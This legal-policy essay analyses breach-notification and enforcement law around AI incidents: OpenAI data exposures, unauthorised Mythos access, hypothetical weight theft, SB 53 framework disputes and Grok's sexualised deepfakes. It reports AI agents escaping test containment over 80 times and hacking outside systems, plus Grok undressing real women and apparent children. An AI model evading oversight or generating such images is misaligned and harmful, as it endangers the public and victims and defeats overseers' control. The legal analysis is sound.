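On 20 March 2023, a software fault, not an intruder, let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline that day and announced later that week that the fault might also have exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. It is therefore doubtful that US state breach-notification laws applied, but the GDPR plainly covered the data.

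Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT at the end of that month and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists the charges, which included failing to notify the breach under Article 33. The breach affected about 440 Italian users, according to Gupta (2024) in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*. It was a small part of the case. The Garante also accused OpenAI of training its models on personal data without a legal basis, giving users inadequate privacy information and failing to verify their ages, and it ordered a six-month public information campaign.

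The Court of Rome suspended the order in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, and the court accepted the first, jurisdiction, without deciding the rest. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out that OpenAI had no EU establishment when the breach happened. However, Ireland's authority had become the lead by the time the Garante issued its decision.

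The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI should have notified the Garante. Three years after the exposure, there was no fine, no information campaign and no precedent on Article 33. The case also shows a practical weakness in the GDPR. A company without an EU office has no lead authority and may have to notify regulators within 72 hours in every country where affected people live. If it later opens an office, the regulator that investigated its failure to notify may lose the case.

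### The Mixpanel breach

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study traffic on its website for software developers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel became aware on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had exported some of its data. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it handed over the affected dataset. OpenAI published its account the next day and began notifying users directly.

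The dataset held names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, and account identifiers. It held no passwords, chats or payment details. California's statute would not have required a notice, because a name and an email address without a password do not meet its definition of personal information.

OpenAI probably had to report the breach to the data protection authority, because the GDPR covers all of this data and, as OpenAI warned, the attacker could use it to write convincing fraudulent emails. EU regulators treat a company as aware of a breach once its supplier has told it. If that happened on 25 November, the 72-hour reporting period ended on 28 November. If Mixpanel's first message already made clear that someone had taken OpenAI users' data, the period began earlier, on a date OpenAI has not published. OpenAI said it was notifying users and organisations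 but did not mention a regulator, so it is unclear whether it filed a report.

OpenAI did more here than US law required. It warned people about fraudulent messages, removed Mixpanel from its services and then ended the relationship. Its first public account was incomplete, and on 19 December it added that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, who it said had received their notices at the same time as everyone else.

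For more sensitive data, California now sets a deadline for this chain of suppliers. Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30-day notice requirement* (2025) explains that a breached vendor must notify the data's owner, which then has 30 days to notify the individuals. This deadline does little to help those individuals if the vendor takes weeks to notify the owner.

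### Unauthorised access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking. It planned to let a limited number of companies test the model. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since, though not for hacking. According to Fortune (2026), one of them was a contractor for an outside company, and this helped the group get in.

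Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". SiliconANGLE reported that Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

These people used the model but, on the published facts, did not copy its weights. None of the general laws clearly required Anthropic to tell anyone, because no exposure of personal data had been reported, Anthropic was still a private company, CIRCIA's duties had not begun, and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules were five months away. Yet the restriction on who could use Mythos was a safety measure, and the public learned from a journalist that it had failed on the first day.

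### A thief copies the weights and nothing else

Suppose an intruder uses an engineer's stolen password to copy the weights of a developer's best model. The intruder takes no customer or employee records, and nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone. The developer is American, has shares listed in New York and sells an app in the EU. Its security team confirms the theft on a Monday morning.

| Law | Does a duty arise? | When, and to whom? | Does it require a remedy? |
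|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach statutes | No, because the thief took no personal information | No notice due | No |
| GDPR Article 33 | Only if the weights count as containing personal data and the theft puts people at risk | Within 72 hours of awareness, to the data protection authority | The report must describe the company's measures, and the authority can order others |
| GDPR Article 34 | Only if the risk to those people is also high | Without undue delay, to the people themselves | The notice must describe the company's measures |
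| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Yes, if the theft is material | Four business days after that finding, in a public filing | No |
| CIRCIA | Not until the final rule takes effect; probably yes after that | Within 72 hours of reasonable belief, to CISA | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Arguably, if the theft weakens the security of the app | 24 hours, 72 hours and a final report, to a national response team and ENISA; affected users must also hear | The company must tell users how to protect themselves where necessary; a wider duty to fix flaws starts in December 2027 |

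If the executives find on Thursday that the theft is material, the public filing is due the following Wednesday. The Cyber Resilience Act's early warning would already have been due on the first Tuesday. Outside these general laws, a developer that had signed the EU Code of Practice would have five days to tell the AI Office. SB 53 would not require a report until someone was hurt.

It is unclear whether stealing a model's weights counts as a personal data breach under the GDPR. Language models can sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. On that view, stealing weights could be a personal data breach affecting a very large number of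 people whom the developer can't identify. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued earlier that year that language models do not store personal data.

The Cyber Resilience Act counts an incident as severe if it could harm a product's ability to protect important data or functions. Theft of a model's weights arguably meets that test, because the thief can look for ways around the app's safeguards at leisure. The developer could answer that the app works exactly as it did before the theft.

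Small changes to the example produce odd results. If the intruder had also copied the Social Security numbers of 600 employees in California, the company would have to write to each of them within 30 days and send the Attorney General a sample letter. The letter would have to describe the stolen numbers but would not have to mention the model. If someone had instead rebuilt an approximation of the model from thousands of ordinary queries, without breaking in, there might be no breach. Gold (2026), in *A new day has dawned*, points out that each query in such an attack may look entirely legitimate.

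Gold's other example is a credit-scoring model that an attacker has corrupted so that it misjudges one group of people. These people are harmed, but the attacker has acquired no records about them. Gold warns that companies in this position risk public alarm and lawsuits if they notify too widely, and enforcement if they stay silent and the incident becomes known later.

None of the laws in the table would get the weights back, and it's doubtful that any law could. But a law could require the developer to close the route the intruder used, preserve the evidence, warn other developers that use the same software, and watch for copies appearing online. The general breach laws leave most of these steps to the developer's judgment.

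### How a stock-market listing changes the answer

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion in its Nasdaq listing, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially submitted draft listing papers to the SEC but had not decided on timing, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. A confidential draft does not trigger Item 1.05, so OpenAI would have no duties under that rule until a registration of its shares took effect.

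A theft of weights like the one in the example would therefore probably require Anthropic to file publicly, while a private OpenAI could keep the same loss from investors and the public unless another law applied. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that a company may know enough to call an incident material before it has all the facts if the intruder reached its "crown jewels" (discussed in JD Supra's *SEC adopts rules on cybersecurity risk*). The weights of a frontier developer's best model are an obvious candidate for that description.

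The Mythos access would be a closer call if it happened today. Anthropic would not be excused on the ground that it happened in a vendor's environment, because the SEC declined to exempt incidents on third-party systems, although a company need not go beyond its usual channels with the vendor to find out more. Anthropic could argue that a few curious users caused it no loss. An investor might reply that strangers using the model on the first day would harm Anthropic more than most companies, because it markets itself on safety and had called this model too dangerous to release.

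If OpenAI had been publicly listed in 2023, it would also have had to consider whether the breach mattered to shareholders. Its executives reasoned that no customer data was missing, but a shareholder may care about stolen designs even if no customer data was taken.

Materiality still leaves a large gap, because it depends on what matters to shareholders. Suppose a thief takes last year's model, which brings in little revenue but can still help someone break into a hospital's network once the thief has removed its safeguards. Even a $1 billion loss would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's market value at its debut. Investors also consider reputation and the risk of lawsuits, not just the size of the loss, but the company could still honestly conclude that the theft was immaterial and file nothing. Most of the people the model puts at risk own no shares in the company, and the danger to them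 is the same however much the company is worth.

Item 1.05 may not last, either. In April 2026, five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to rescind or greatly narrow it, as Gharia (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*. The SEC's chair had invited comments on the wider disclosure rules linked to Item 1.05.

Without Item 1.05, a listed company would still be liable for misleading its investors. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet, Google's parent, over reports that described data-security failures as a risk when the company had already found one and kept it quiet. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. Such a lawsuit penalizes a misleading statement years later, and the money goes to shareholders.

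## When a company's published safety promises become enforceable

A company can get into legal trouble for misleading the public about safety as well as for misleading its shareholders. Under consumer-protection law, a business that says one thing about its safety practices and does another may have committed a deceptive practice. SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. A company's duties under both laws therefore depend largely on what it has said publicly.

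### How a framework becomes a duty

SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer protects its models from theft or tampering (Fortune, 2026). It mostly leaves the developer to decide what to promise on each subject. The law bans misleading statements about compliance, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A company's duty under SB 53 to follow its published safety framework can apply to events that the law's reporting rules don't cover. Suppose a framework requires two employees to approve any copying of model weights, but the company lets engineers copy them alone, and a thief uses that gap to steal the weights. The theft is not a critical safety incident unless someone is hurt, but the company broke SB 53 when it stopped requiring the second approval.

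### Broken promises as deception

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a practice "fraudulent", the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. To prove it "unlawful", the state can rely on breaches of other statutes, which could include SB 53. A court can order the business to stop and to return money, and the state can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total can be large if a court counts every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh.

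The federal equivalent is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. To prove unfairness, which doesn't depend on a promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it.

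Deception law can also make a company's voluntary promises enforceable. By the start of October 2026, OpenAI and other developers had agreed with the White House to more internal oversight and independent audits. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, describes the agreement as nonbinding. But if a developer told its customers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. A general promise of "more oversight" would be much harder to enforce. OpenAI's Chris Lehane acknowledged that the developers would have to make their commitments more specific.

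### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "high" cyber rating

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group led by Tyler Johnston, made the first prominent complaint under SB 53, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which rates models' dangerous abilities and sets safeguards for them.

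According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that a high cyber rating alone did not require the extra safeguards. In the safety report published with the model, it said they were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it.

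On OpenAI's reading, the next question was whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it did not, based on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

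OpenAI could have avoided much of this dispute by openly amending its framework, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it presented the autonomy condition as part of the text's original meaning. If a court rejected that reading, it might still have to decide whether the explanation in the safety report counted as an amendment.

One good argument for leniency is that if a cautious rating brings extra legal duties and a risk of fines, companies have a reason to rate their models lower. In the safety report, OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached the high threshold but was treating it as high anyway. Johnston thought a violation of SB 53 would be "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little, letting a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

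The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws, but it would not confirm or deny any investigation.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing loss-of-control assessment

The Midas Project's second complaint, in September 2026, relied instead on the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to comply with SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI must assign the model a "risk tier" from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own safeguards.

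OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It published no risk tiers for any of them. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53 during the year.

OpenAI had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face incident exposed two months before Astra's release.

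OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". On this view, the newer framework describes existing work and doesn't commit OpenAI to a separate set of ratings.

This defence is weaker than the one OpenAI offered in February because the newer framework, as Forlini describes it, goes beyond explanation and says that OpenAI will assign the tiers. OpenAI could argue that it assigned them privately and never promised to publish them. However, SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed loss of control, and it seems to have broken the framework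 if it made no such assessment. Its best remaining argument is probably that its other evaluations covered the same risk under a different name.

### How vague wording helps the company that wrote it

In both disputes OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that determined whether the rule applied. An outsider who disagrees has to show that OpenAI's reading was wrong, often without access to the test results.

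Courts normally read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A safety framework isn't a contract with the state, though, and courts can be reluctant to fine a company for breaking a rule it reasonably understood differently. No court has decided which approach applies to SB 53. Until one does, a company has good reason to write "where appropriate" instead of naming a test score or a deadline.

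Ambiguous wording protects a company less under deception law. The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception says that if a claim has more than one reasonable meaning and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Suppose a developer says that "people oversee every high-risk test" but means that an employee reads the logs a week later. A reader could reasonably think that somebody watches each test as it happens, and the FTC could hold the developer to that meaning. Very vague claims such as "we take safety seriously" usually don't create liability, because courts treat them as sales talk that nobody relies on.

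### California's investigation and lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the office had served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. Under California law, such a subpoena can demand documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses to comply, the state has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

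Bonta also has leverage that applies only to OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, he agreed not to oppose the plan in return for binding commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report, says that these include security commitments and a committee that reviews each model's safety and can stop a release. OpenAI can't rewrite this agreement alone, as it could a safety framework.

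The agreement may not help much. The power to stop a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the restructuring, also saw warning signs that OpenAI's nonprofit parent might not be exercising the independent oversight that the agreements were meant to ensure.

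On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53 or the restructuring agreement. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim of unlawful business practices.

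The deception claim rests on OpenAI's public assurances. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Breaking an internal policy is evidence that the public assurance was false, even if it isn't illegal in itself.

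According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. But in its published timeline, OpenAI says it traced the activity itself and then told Hugging Face. The discrepancy matters because the state is trying to show that OpenAI's monitoring was much worse than the company had told the public.

The nuisance claim doesn't require a broken promise. California must show that OpenAI's testing unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public. In its complaint, the state argues that any computer connected to the internet could be at risk, and that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state wins, the court could order OpenAI to remove the hazard, for example by changing how it contains its tests.

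OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC began its own investigation in the summer of 2026. On 14 October it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the agency asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for possible consumer-protection violations.

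The request for marketing material makes sense in a deception case, because the FTC needs to compare the companies' statements to customers with their incident records. The agency also planned to question senior executives under oath. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. As with the California subpoena, the FTC would need a court order to compel anyone who refused.

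| | California Attorney General | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| What it can compel | Documents, written answers and testimony | The same |
| Orders available | Injunctions and removal of a nuisance, through a court | An order to stop the practice and change safeguards, or a court injunction |
| Money | Up to $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law; up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Usually no fine for a first violation; more than $50,000 per violation of an existing order |
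| Where it stands | Suit filed on 16 November 2026 | Gathering documents and testimony |

FTC orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments, so an order against OpenAI or Anthropic could matter more to the company than the fines in SB 53. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

Other states have similar powers. Alabama used its deceptive-practices law to subpoena OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026). Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

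### Whether general powers are enough

The case for relying on general law has strengthened since July. California's emergency office said that the Hugging Face incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, yet Bonta sued over it within four months. His investigation also produced the figure of more than 80 losses of control. Under the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law, a court can order a company to change how it tests its models, even when the incident involved an unreleased model and injured nobody.

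Private groups can use some of these powers too, although they can't sue for SB 53's penalties. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction against all five. But private plaintiffs under that law must show that the practice cost them money or property, which may be difficult for organisations that no AI agent attacked.

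These powers are slow, however. They set no deadline for reporting an incident to the state, so an investigation usually starts after officials learn of the problem some other way. Duball reports that OpenAI notified 100 third parties about misaligned activity by its models, but announced this only on 30 September and used its own criteria. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

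A lawsuit can then take years. Local governments in California sued lead-paint manufacturers in 2000, won on a public nuisance claim, and settled for $305 million in 2019. An AI developer may have replaced the model, the testing environment and most of the staff involved long before a case like that ends. A judge can order temporary measures sooner, but only if the state presents strong enough evidence early.

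Deception law also gives careful companies an incentive to promise less, because a detailed published containment plan is easier to break than a few general sentences. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to address certain subjects, but it sets no minimum quality for what they write.

Unfairness and nuisance claims partly answer this objection because they don't depend on what the company promised. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel group Wyndham for unfair data-security practices even though no statute set out the required precautions. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do. A court order requiring "adequate containment" of AI agents could have the same problem, since no binding technical standard defines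 it.

Detecting a broken promise is also much easier when the evidence is public. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published frameworks with its published safety reports, but it couldn't see whether staff skipped an internal check. Employees and outside evaluators sometimes can. Duball reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, and that one of the three had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face review. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about telling outsiders that the company isn't following its framework.

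## Grok's sexualised images and orders to stop a continuing harm

In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, and Grok did so. X and xAI belong to the same corporate group. The pictures were public, so people could learn about them without an incident report, but it was unclear who could make the company stop and how quickly.

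Incident-reporting laws were of little help. SB 53 had just come into force, but a humiliating image causes no bodily injury and doesn't fit any of the law's four categories of incident. EU law is less clear, because serious harm to mental health or a large-scale infringement of fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, and xAI had signed the reporting chapter of the Code of Practice. But in January 2026 the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to report.

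### Warnings and restrictions

- 5 August 2025: The Verge reports that the "spicy" setting of Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video app, made nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift. Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites the article when it asks officials to investigate, together with fourteen other groups.
- Late December 2025: Users on X begin asking Grok to alter photographs of real people. In August the feature had been part of a separate app that put some obstacles in the way of using real photographs, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).
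- Start of January 2026: X's safety account warns that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content will face consequences.
- 7 January: Grok is still making the images, Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reports.
- 9 January: X limits image generation by its Grok account to paying subscribers.
- 14 January: xAI announces limits on image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026).

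X's warning shows that the company knew about the problem by the start of January, about a week and a half before it restricted every user. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

### Estimates of scale

The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, starting on 25 December, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, cites an analysis of 20,000 images that Grok made between Christmas and New Year. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be children.

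The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 23,000 sexualised images of people who looked like children in eleven days. Vergnolle writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is too strong because the group extrapolated from a sample and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even if the true number was half as large, Grok was making more than a thousand such images a day.

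### Whether the restrictions worked

Limiting the feature to subscribers probably reduced the number of images and made users easier to identify, but anyone who paid could still use it. The 14 January measures went further. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that X said Grok would stop undressing real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal. Because this kind of block depends on the user's location, a user in a country where this is legal could still make a picture of a woman in London, and her colleagues could still see it.

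Reuters tested Grok after these changes and published the results in early February. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) notes that Grok still made sexualised images in these tests, even when the reporters told it that the people shown had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the Grok platform. Fixing the generator does not remove images already hosted. In October the UK regulator disclosed further restrictions on Grok, nine months after xAI had announced limits for everyone.

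### What the authorities demanded

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same on 11 January. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, began investigating X on 12 January, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced another investigation on 26 January.

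| Authority | Duty invoked | What the company had to do | How fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair competition | Stop making the images and stop helping others to make or publish them | Immediately, and confirm its steps within five days | xAI had announced restrictions two days earlier; the letter itself imposed no penalty |
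| Ofcom | Online Safety Act duties to assess the risk of illegal content, keep users from encountering it and remove it | Answer Ofcom's questions and meet the Act's existing duties | "Swiftly" once aware of the content; no number of hours | Case open, with no provisional finding by mid-October |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act duties to assess and reduce systemic risks | Preserve its documents on Grok until the end of 2026 and meet the Act's existing duties | No fixed deadline for reducing a risk | Case open in early December |
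| Indonesia and Malaysia | National rules on online content | Add safeguards to get access restored | Blocks took effect at once | Both restored access by early February |

Bonta's letter was the most direct demand, because it was addressed to the developer and covered "facilitating or aiding and abetting" as well as making the images. xAI therefore could not answer it simply by blaming users. CalMatters (2026) reported that one of the laws behind it was only two weeks old. But a cease-and-desist letter isn't a court order, so Bonta would have had to sue to enforce it. He acknowledged xAI's new restrictions in the letter, but other states were less satisfied. *35 AGs Demand X Crack Down On Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (Santoni, 2026) reported that 35 attorneys general had written to xAI by 26 January demanding stronger action.

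Ofcom has stronger powers but can use them against a narrower range of services. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to cut off a site's payments and advertising or block it in the UK, even before the case ends. But the Online Safety Act mainly regulates services on which users share content with each other. On 3 February Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that many standalone chatbots fall partly or wholly outside the Act. Ofcom could therefore pursue X over a picture that Grok posted there, but it might have no power over the same picture if a user made it privately in the Grok app.

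The procedure is also slow. Ofcom spent part of February and March testing Grok on its own accounts and devices. In October, after X fixed a fault in its age checks, Ofcom dropped the part of the case about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before deciding.

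The Commission's case depends on whether Grok counts as part of X. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and again before they deploy a feature that could critically change those risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that in one of them X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to assess it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid the duty by choosing which products to leave out of its assessments.

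The Commission can impose interim measures in urgent cases, but its proceedings otherwise take years. It opened an earlier case against X in December 2023. Two years later, it fined the company €120 million over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. Vergnolle adds that the US administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the Act less.

A company may change its behaviour before an investigation ends. xAI restricted all users two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, in the same week that California began its own and just after two countries blocked Grok. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these mattered most, but all the investigations were still undecided when xAI acted. A national block is quick, but it cuts off lawful uses and leaves the existing images online everywhere else.

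### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, the main federal law on removing such images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes publishing them a crime. Section 3 of the Act gives platforms a separate duty to remove them, which took effect on 19 May 2026. It covers deepfakes as well as real photographs and works in four steps:

1. The victim, or someone acting for the victim, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that the victim did not consent to its publication.
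2. The platform removes the image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request.
3. Within the same 48 hours, it makes reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.
4. If the platform fails to act, the victim can complain to the agency that enforces Section 3, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026). Fox LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) reported that the agency wrote to more than a dozen large companies, including X, before the deadline. The FTC then warned twelve "nudify" sites, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes.

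The Act has advantages over the British and European duties. It sets a deadline in hours, the victim can trigger that deadline, and no regulator has to complete an investigation first. But its remedy applies to one image at a time.

Suppose a woman finds a fake nude of herself on X at noon on Monday and immediately sends a valid request. X has until noon on Wednesday to remove the picture and any identical copies it knows of. On Wednesday afternoon, another user gives Grok the same photograph and asks for a different pose. This is a new image, so she has to find it and send another request. Section 3 does not oblige xAI to change the model, however many requests she sends. At the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimated rate, Grok would have made about 4,000 sexualised images of children in 48 hours.

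The FTC's warnings to the nudify sites have the same limit. A site whose whole business is making fake nude images of people could comply with Section 3 by promptly removing each image when a victim complains, although it might break other laws.

### Laws that reach the image generator

Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has banned some of these systems outright. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new text. It forbids companies to put on the market a system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to a provider in either of two cases:

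- Making such images is the system's intended purpose.
- Such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to "correct observed or reported misuse".

The second case fits a general chatbot like Grok, and the last words of that case come close to a true duty to remedy harm. Once people report that users are getting around a filter, the provider has to repair the filter as well as delete the pictures. The European Parliament and Council's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents such images or makes them sufficiently less likely. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

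The ban sets no deadline for a repair. It covers only pictures that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and its preamble expressly excludes partial nudity that shows neither. Many of Grok's pictures of women in bikinis would therefore probably remain lawful under this rule. In January, X had promised to stop Grok from making bikini pictures where local law forbids them, which in this respect goes further than the EU ban.

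Enforcement has started slowly. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament were worried that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge any law, but the ban is likely to be harder to enforce against anonymous sites than against xAI, which has European users and revenue to lose.

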